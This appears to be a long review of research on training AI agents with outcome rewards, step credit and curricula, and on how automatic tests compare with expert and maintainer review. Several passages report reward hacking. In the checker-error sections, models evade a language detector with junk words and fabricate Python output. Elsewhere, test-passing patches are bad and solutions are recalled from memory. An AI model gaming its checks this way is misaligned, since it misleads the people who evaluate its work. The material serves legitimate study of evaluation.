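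Pu and colleagues also claim that training taught the model to solve tasks it could not have solved by trying repeatedly. They base this on CANOPY solving more tasks in a single run than the 58.9% that the original model solved at least once in four tries. Four tries are too few to establish this, since a model that solves a task 5% of the time has only a 19% chance of solving it at least once in four tries.

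The same approach worked on software repair. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 problems from real code repositories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests decide whether a patch is correct. The success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger limit on turns and text. No training problem came from a repository in the test set, though Chen, Wang and Qu note that weak tests and leaked data inflate many published SWE-bench results. Some settings differed from those used on AppWorld, including the group size of 16 and a penalty of 0.2 for producing no usable patch, so the result supports the general approach more than the particular AppWorld settings.

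### What the ablations can show

To find out which parts of CANOPY mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. The results are for the normal set with the 50-turn limit.

| Change | Success rate | Difference from full method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Average the loss within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
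| Leave out the hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| Remove the penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

The smaller groups seem to confirm the argument about mixed results, but the run with groups of 8 also used only a quarter as many attempts. Pu and colleagues didn't run a comparison that would separate these effects, such as groups of 8 for four times as many rounds, and they call it the most important open check on their central claim. The version with two updates per batch is also hard to interpret, because it halves the number of attempts behind each update, doubles the number of updates, and makes the second update rely on slightly outdated behaviour, all at the same time.

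Partial credit made little difference, which is evidence against the view that agents need it to learn. The 1.8-point gap doesn't establish that partial credit is harmful, because Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once and describe the gap as suggestive.

AppWorld's training tasks also soon became easy for the model. Groups with no successes disappeared within about ten rounds, and the average training reward eventually exceeded 0.99. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups after the easier ones had become routine, which explains why leaving out the hardest tasks might hurt. However, the experiment provides little evidence about tasks so difficult that even groups of 32 attempts would rarely contain a success. Both domains also have automatic checks, and Pu and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research or other tasks without such checks.

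### Giving credit to individual turns

CANOPY makes an outcome score more informative by collecting more attempts. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts more information from each attempt. It reruns the final tests after every turn and gives the agent credit when more of them pass.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two others, labelled Gym and Work. Three tests check these changes. One agent reads the list of alarms and says the task is done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but forgets Work. Both fail, so they receive the same outcome score, although the second did two thirds of the job.

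ProCredit defines progress, Φ, as the share of initially failing tests that now pass. The reward for turn t is

r_t = c × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

where c is 0.5. Moving the wake-up alarm therefore earns 0.167, turning off Gym earns another 0.167, and reading the list earns nothing. Each turn also gets credit for what happens later. If R is the outcome score and T the last turn, the credit for turn t before any comparison with other turns is

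G_t = R + c × (Φ_T − Φ_(t−1))

For the agent that forgot Work, reading the list and moving the wake-up alarm each get 0.333 credit, turning off Gym gets 0.167, and declaring the task complete gets 0. Reading the list gets as much credit as the change that follows it, so the method doesn't discourage the agent from gathering information. ProCredit then subtracts the average credit over all turns in all attempts at the task, and adds a GRPO-style comparison of whole attempts based on R + cΦ_T.

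Using existing tests to reward an agent for intermediate states isn't strictly outcome-only training, but it needs no human labels or learned judge, only access to the environment during training. It helps less when all the tests start passing at the last turn. A necessary step that temporarily breaks something can also get too little credit, less than the step after it, even if the whole attempt succeeds.

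Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, with three training runs for each method and size:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 19.5% | 37.3% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| GRPO, final progress added to the score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
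| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

ProCredit had the highest average at every size, but its lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models got larger. Even the 4.1-point lead is uncertain because the competing method's results had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. ProCredit's 5.2-point lead over plain GRPO on the smallest model is clearer. On the challenge set, ProCredit led the best outcome-only method by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points at the three sizes. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit less because they fail less often, so measuring progress adds less information.

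Rewarding progress helped mainly when the credit went to the right turn. Adding final progress to the score of the whole attempt produced no consistent gain over GRPO.

Step rewards can also cause problems. In one test, Ma and colleagues discounted rewards by 5% for every turn of delay, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Every extra turn then reduced the credit for earlier ones, so the model learned to finish sooner. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the average attempt at the hardest tasks fell from 31 turns to 24, and the success rate on those tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

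### Deriving step credit from the final outcome

Researchers can't rerun tests after each turn when there is only a final answer to check. For this case, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the agent say which of its steps mattered, then compare its choices across attempts. In their paper, *Self-Credit*, they trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. When the transcript gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the earlier turns containing important evidence.

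An agent could abuse this by citing everything. Self-Credit therefore looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a search, the method strengthens the update for that search in successful attempts. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, the penalty in failed attempts gets larger. A search cited by both gets no extra credit. The adjusted advantage is

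A_t = w_t × A

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt and w_t is the weight for turn t.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions, Self-Credit raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 3.6% to 40.6%. GRPO reached 27.7%, but it could not shorten its transcript. SUPO, which writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit, is a fairer comparison and reached 32.1%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit reached 47.0% and SUPO 36.9%. The test has only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point gap between Self-Credit and SUPO on the smaller model is about seven questions.

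The agent's choice of citations seems to be informative. When Yin and colleagues replaced its citations with random ones, the smaller model scored 32.5%, about the same as SUPO. Comparing attempts was important too, as the model's score fell to 28.9% with citations but no comparison across attempts.

Self-Credit still depends on a mixture of successes and failures. If every attempt fails, A is 0 for all of them, and multiplying it by a weight still gives 0. Self-Credit can help an agent learn more from its successes, but it doesn't replace the extra attempts that CANOPY uses to find them. ProCredit can learn from some groups with no successes. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 55% of such groups for the smallest model contained attempts that made different amounts of progress.

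Giving credit to individual steps does not always help. GiGPO, which groups similar situations across attempts and compares what the agent did next, scored below GRPO at all three model sizes in Ma and colleagues' main comparison. In Yin and colleagues' test on research questions, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 34.3%.

### Do the findings conflict?

CANOPY succeeded without step credit and ProCredit benefited from it, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both found that adding partial credit to the final score made little difference. ProCredit's gain came from assigning progress to particular turns, which Pu and colleagues did not test.

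Ma and colleagues also trained on far fewer attempts. They used 10,000 in total, in groups of 8, while CANOPY used about 26 times as many. With the same 50-turn limit, ProCredit's 9-billion-parameter model scored 78.2%, close to the 79.5% of CANOPY's 14-billion-parameter model. Step credit may therefore achieve similar results with fewer attempts, but the models belong to different generations, so this comparison can't show how many attempts it saves.

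Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the 16.4-point loss from smaller groups is not a general rule. With groups of 8, plain GRPO reached 72.8% in their experiment with the 9-billion-parameter model, while Pu and colleagues got only 63.1% despite using a larger model and 64,800 attempts. The newer model, the lower learning rate or some other difference evidently mattered at least as much as the group size.

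Results conflict more sharply on how to update the model. LOOP reuses each batch for several updates, and Chen and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model slightly reduced performance. Pu and colleagues found that reusing batches and removing the penalty both hurt. A plausible explanation is how often each model trained on the same tasks. In CANOPY's run without the penalty, the variety of the model's behaviour collapsed only after about 70 rounds, when it had trained on every task about 70 times. Ma and colleagues also omitted the penalty, but their 50 smaller rounds covered each task only about 14 times.

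The variation between Ma and colleagues' repeated runs also suggests that the smaller losses in CANOPY's ablations could be due to chance. For their outcome-only methods on the normal set, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points. If CANOPY's runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain losses of 16 or 17 points, but it might explain losses of 5 to 7 points.

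Researchers could directly test whether larger groups can replace credit for individual turns by training the same model with groups of 8 and 32 attempts, with and without that credit, while keeping the total number of attempts equal. If ProCredit's advantage disappeared with larger groups, more exploration would substitute for crediting individual turns. If the advantage remained, developers would have reason to use both.

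### Do skills carry over to longer tasks?

Even efficient training becomes expensive when each attempt takes days or months. Developers could avoid much of the cost if agents trained on short tasks could do longer ones.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested this with chains of primary-school mathematics problems. The answer to each problem supplies a number in the next, so one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, and the model was scored only on that answer. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter in the third. The model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five.

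| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradually up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Gradually up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

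Training on single problems barely helped the model solve chains of them. If mistakes were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve about 69% of pairs, but the untrained model solved only 35.1%. It was worse at tracking and using intermediate answers than at solving the problems. Training only on chains of five didn't work either, because the model rarely got one right. Training on a random mixture of lengths did even worse, with the model solving only 12.7% of pairs.

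Gradual training carried over to chains longer than any the model had practised. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model succeeded more than twice as often on chains of four and five. The gains on chains of six to eight were small, but even a small gain can be enough to start the next stage of training. After practising chains of up to five, the model solved 3.5% of chains of six. By Pu and colleagues' formula, a group of 32 attempts would then contain both successes and failures 68% of the time. For the model trained on single problems, which had a success rate of 0.25%, the figure would be 8%.

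Motwani and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. In their analysis, training directly on chains of length H requires a batch that grows exponentially with H, while with gradual training the batch needed at each stage grows only in proportion to H. They assume that each additional step requires a separate skill and that the model keeps the skills it has already learned.

The training also improved the model's accuracy on some problems outside the chains. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. In all these tests, a small model writes one response and doesn't have to deal with files, applications or unexpected events.

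On AppWorld, LOOP improved on the challenge set without training on the hardest tasks. CANOPY trained with a limit of 50 turns and did better when Pu and colleagues raised the limit to 100 for testing, especially on the challenge set, where its success rate rose by 11.5 points. But they also made the model's choices less random in the 100-turn test, which could account for part of the gain. The untrained model also improved with the larger limit, from 22.8% to 32.4% on the normal set, so the ability to use extra turns didn't come entirely from training.

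### Year-long tasks

These results bear on a dispute about whether AI systems can learn to carry out projects that last months or years. Sceptics argue that such projects produce rewards too slowly and too rarely for AI systems to learn from them. If each of CANOPY's 259,200 attempts took a month, they would add up to 21,600 years of work.

One reply is that people complete long projects without first training on many similar ones. The engineers who first sent astronauts to the Moon had not practised on hundreds of earlier landings. They combined skills learned on shorter tasks and kept working towards a distant goal. If an AI system could do the same, developers wouldn't need thousands of year-long attempts to train it.

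In the chained-problem experiments, training on single problems barely improved performance on pairs, so skill at the individual steps may not be enough. The experiments also show that a model can learn to combine steps and then apply that ability to somewhat longer chains. The main dispute is over how far this ability extends beyond the training length. Motwani and colleagues tested chains up to 1.6 times as long as those in training, and Pu and colleagues doubled the number of turns. Going from a half-hour task to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve doublings.

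Gradual training wouldn't remove the delay if agents had to practise at every stage. Repeating CANOPY's 90 rounds with half-year tasks would take 45 years. The reply therefore holds only if skills carry over across many doublings without further training, and neither experiment tests that. The Moon landing is also an imperfect comparison, because the engineers learned from test flights and failures throughout the project. An agent whose weights stay fixed during an attempt would have to learn from its notes and transcript instead.

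## How automatic checks compare with expert review

The training experiments on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified relied on tests to tell good attempts from bad ones. Tests can accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). Expert reviewers make both errors too. The choice between tests and expert review depends on how often each makes these errors and whether a model in training can exploit them.

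### The two errors in 100 attempts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to fix a bug, and 30 of the fixes are good. The tests reject 20% of the good fixes and accept 10% of the bad ones.

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fixes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Bad fixes | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The measured success rate is 31%, almost exactly the true rate, because the tests reject nearly as many good fixes as they accept bad ones. But 7 of the 31 accepted fixes are bad. On a harder bug, where only 5 of the 100 fixes are good, the same tests would accept 4 good fixes and 9 or 10 bad ones, so about 70% of the accepted fixes would be bad.

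Training depends on the difference in average reward between good and bad work. Here a good fix earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1, a difference of 0.7 where perfect tests would give 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write this difference as

J = 1 − (share of bad work accepted) − (share of good work rejected)

If the errors are random and J is positive, training still favours good work, but the model learns more slowly. If J is 0, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours bad work.

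However, the errors may not be random. Suppose all seven accepted bad fixes use the same trick, such as hiding the error message, and the tests accept that trick every time. The trick scores 1, while a good fix scores 0.8 on average. Under GRPO, the average advantage is +1.49 for the trick, +1.06 for a good fix and −0.67 for any other bad fix. Training would therefore reinforce the trick more than good fixes, even though the table is unchanged.

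The six rejected good fixes might also have something in common, such as a function name that doesn't match the one in the tests. The model would learn to avoid that name, which does little harm if it can write equally good fixes without it. The harm is much greater if the tests reject the best approach, or the only one.

### What each error does in training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker for sums of decimal numbers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. With an accurate checker, training raised two small models from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. When the checker rejected correct answers, the models mostly just took longer to improve. When it rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then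 got better at the sums.

Accepting bad answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, by about step 50 nearly every attempt passed and progress stopped. Other versions accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output.

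The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed the trained models. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value. The checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

Using a correct checker at one step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. If expert review served as the correct checker, a small amount might be enough for some flawed tests but far too little for others.

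Planted errors may be easier to exploit than those in real test suites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, scoring one with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other with a newer set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out problems scored with the newer tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points.

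About 48% of the programs that the original tests wrongly rewarded had real bugs. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and their share did not grow during training. The small model seems to have made ordinary coding errors, with no general trick for training to reinforce. Zhang limits the finding to models of this size and 400 training steps, so a more capable model might learn to exploit the same weak tests.

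Different kinds of automatic checks tend to make different errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, often because of notation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Software tests err more often by accepting bad work. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attacker was searching for such patches, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent trying to fix the bug would submit one.

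### Work that passes tests but fails review

*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compared tests with human review of work by an early-2025 agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic set of tools. The agent worked alone on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The researchers scored the agent's work with the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw. The work passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

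The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions to see whether the projects could merge them, meaning add them to their code, without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
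| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each had at least three kinds of defect. The researchers estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average. For the four that had passed the automatic checks, they put the average at 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

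Only four submissions passed, which is a very small sample. If half of all passing work were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable work 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff rather than the maintainers who decide what goes into the projects' code. Still, apart from errors in the core function, the defects were about as common in work that passed as in work that failed. Training a model on these tests would therefore provide little direct reward for better documentation or formatting.

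A larger study by METR, published in March 2026, had four actual maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In the main comparison, the maintainers judged only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the researchers counted all others as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

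The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Before this adjustment, the models scored 34.9 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests, and the adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

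The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

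It's unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is growing. Across the five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The comparison was also hard on the agents, because they got one try and could not revise their work after feedback, which human developers usually can. METR says better prompting could probably resolve many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The study was lenient in one respect, because maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which the earlier study had counted as a defect. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so later models may do better.

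### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark's tests rejected too many good solutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, those tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue being solved. In 2024, the company had software engineers screen 1,699 problems, and 500 that passed became the new benchmark.

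Many faulty tests also remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

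One task asked for a code-analysis tool to recognise Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, where faulty tests are likely to be common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The unaudited problems may also include some with faulty tests.

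In the March study by METR, by contrast, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The results are compatible because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged patches that agents had actually written. If an agent writes a bad patch for a problem with an unfair test, rejecting it is still correct. The 27 issues were also not a random sample.

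A model can also pass unfair tests by remembering the original fix, while one that solves the problem in its own way fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model recalled from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in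 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks were broken, then the models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. The score therefore can't be read simply as an underestimate of what the models can do.

Both audits come from a company that competes on these benchmarks. The Decoder suggested that the first may have had a strategic motive, since leaked solutions can inflate rival models' scores. But the published examples let others check the main claim about unfair tests, and outsiders have also criticised SWE-bench Pro. Its designers tried to make strict tests fair by adding a list of requirements to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objects that these lists often include details of the original fix that the tests never check.

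### What similar final scores can hide

Agents can reach similar scores in very different ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up software and training small models, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model attempted each task three times, for 756 attempts. A verifier scored the results from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution.

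GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar averages, 0.663 and 0.652. To find out how the models reached these averages, the researchers used fixed rules to calculate three more scores from the record of each attempt. "Solution framing" measures how quickly the agent reached good results, "execution" how reliably its changes worked, and "feedback control" how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks.

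| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Share of best result reached in the first scored round | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| Scored rounds per attempt | 10.1 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.5 started lower and improved over many rounds, while Gemini got most of its result at once. Gemini's higher score for feedback control comes partly from how the researchers calculated it, because an agent that submits fewer versions has fewer chances to make things worse. After a setback, Gemini earned 32% of the available credit for recovering, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

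Reporting only the best of several attempts hides unreliability. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 in best score. High scores also did not indicate original ideas. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three counted as new approaches after classification by a model and a manual check.

The study is evidence that a log contains useful information beyond the final score, but it doesn't compare the score with expert judgement. The process measures depend on the same verifier as the score, so the verifier's mistakes affect them too. Li and colleagues include employees of Meituan, which makes LongCat-2.0, one of the seven models, although it ranked only sixth on average score.

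An agent can also reach the right answer while skipping a required step. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research questions. On a question about Formula One results, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but added up the points itself when it should have used a code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but got the answer wrong. Skipping the code tool does no harm if the sum is correct, but in medicine or law someone may need to verify how the agent reached its answer.

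### How reliable are the reviewers?

The maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged, so their scoring is imprecise. A sceptic could argue that the gap METR found reflects the maintainers' taste, and that the tests are the fairer measure.

The maintainers' other ratings suggest that taste explains only part of the gap. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to an acceptable version, and they rated about 85% of those patches at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement was therefore about finishing touches. But even when METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

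The adjustment for noisy reviewers may overstate the share of agents' patches that are good, because it is exact only if reviewers never accept a bad patch. Suppose half of an agent's patches are good, and the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. They would accept 39% overall. The adjustment divides this by 0.68, which gives 57% instead of the true 50%.

Each patch went to only one maintainer, so nobody knows how often two would agree. This also makes the differences between projects hard to interpret. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, who may have been stricter or more lenient than others.

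In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers chose the same category as the AI-assisted review 74% of the time for the problems it identified. They disagreed less about whether a task was broken at all, and "not broken" was never the most common human verdict on a flagged task. A filter had already picked out these tasks as suspicious, so agreement on ordinary tasks could be lower.

Developers who used such scores for training could reduce random disagreement by paying for more reviews of each patch. If each reviewer independently accepts a good patch 68% of the time, a majority of five would accept it 81% of the time. More reviewers wouldn't help if they all reject the patch for the same reason, such as a project standard that has changed since the original merge.

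A model would learn the reviewers' shared tastes along with everything else they reward. This is partly desirable, since maintainers' preferences reflect what makes code easy to change, but one project's preferences may be a poor guide for another. METR points out that many projects need less documentation and testing than the two in its first study. It also considers whether such standards will matter less once AI systems do more of the maintenance, but thinks this is somewhat unlikely.

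Software can check some of developers' preferences without a reviewer. Formatting tools already enforce many style rules, and other programs can measure how much of the code is run by its tests. Fixed rules are less useful for deciding whether documentation explains the right things or whether a patch will make the next change harder.

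## Experiments that reward judgement of the approach

If tests miss much of what maintainers care about, developers could train models on judgements of the work, either alongside test results or instead of them. Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and people can check each step.

### Feedback on steps in mathematics

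In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. One version imitated complete solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process feedback because people supplied every step. The other learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated this for up to five rounds.

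The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% with imitation and 23.5% with answers only. The answers-only version needed far less human input, a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But among correctly answered problems, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of its solutions, compared with 11.4% for imitation. These rates are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. If an error counts only when both annotators saw it, the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%.

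In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The answer-only model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. Because 12 is the right answer, training on outcomes reinforces the false statement along with the arithmetic.

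Uesato and colleagues also trained a judge to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had been trained on only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Using the judge's scores as the reward instead of checking the answer cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

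*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback for training a judge, and left the model that writes the solutions unchanged. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. One judge learned from these labels and another from final answers. The step judge scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being right. Twenty steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08.

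Each judge then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The step judge's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, the step judge scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

That comparison is confounded. The two judges learned from different solutions, and some of the outcome judge's training labels were misleading, because checking final answers gives a positive label to any solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues used the large step judge in place of human labellers and trained small judges on identical solutions. Judges that learned where the first mistake was did best, judges that learned only whether a solution contained a mistake came second, and judges that learned only whether the final answer was right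 did worst. Misleading labels therefore explain part of the outcome judge's disadvantage, and not knowing where the mistake was explains another part.

Neither experiment tried large-scale reinforcement learning on final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later learned that way and showed that a model can get right answers in mathematics without step labels. Using step labels directly as a reward also proved risky, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that models learn to exploit step-level judges. But R1-Zero's accuracy doesn't measure how often a right answer rests on a wrong step, so it doesn't overturn Uesato and colleagues' finding about faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes newer work that penalises wrong steps even when the answer is right.

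### How a rubric becomes one number

Many tasks have no answer to check. For these, researchers often use a rubric. Someone writes a list of criteria, a judge decides whether the attempt meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A single pass/fail test is the special case with one criterion. Since the result is one number, the training algorithm works as before.

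Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new way of training a small model beats the old one, and a judge reads the logs of two attempts.

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on data it did not use to choose settings | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Gives both methods the same computing time | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves other people's files alone | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats each run with different random seeds | 0.7 | Yes | No |
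| Explains its choice of dataset | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

In attempt A, the AI tuned settings on the test data, so the improvement it reports may not be real, and repeating the runs wouldn't reveal that. Attempt B's result is sound but uncertain, and a few more runs would settle it. Training reinforces both attempts equally despite this difference.

Doubling the weight of the first criterion would separate them, at 0.59 and 0.80. Attempt A would still earn more than half the available reward for a worthless result, because in a weighted sum, points on minor criteria can make up for a fatal fault. Multiplying the whole score by the first criterion, as Liu and colleagues do with correctness in their speed score, would give attempt A zero. This works only for faults that the rubric's writer knew in advance would be fatal.

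Ties also reduce what a model can learn from a group of attempts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, so the reward doesn't show which response in those pairs is better.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a fault as fatal when the context makes it so, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. This version did best overall in their experiments.

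### Training on rubric scores

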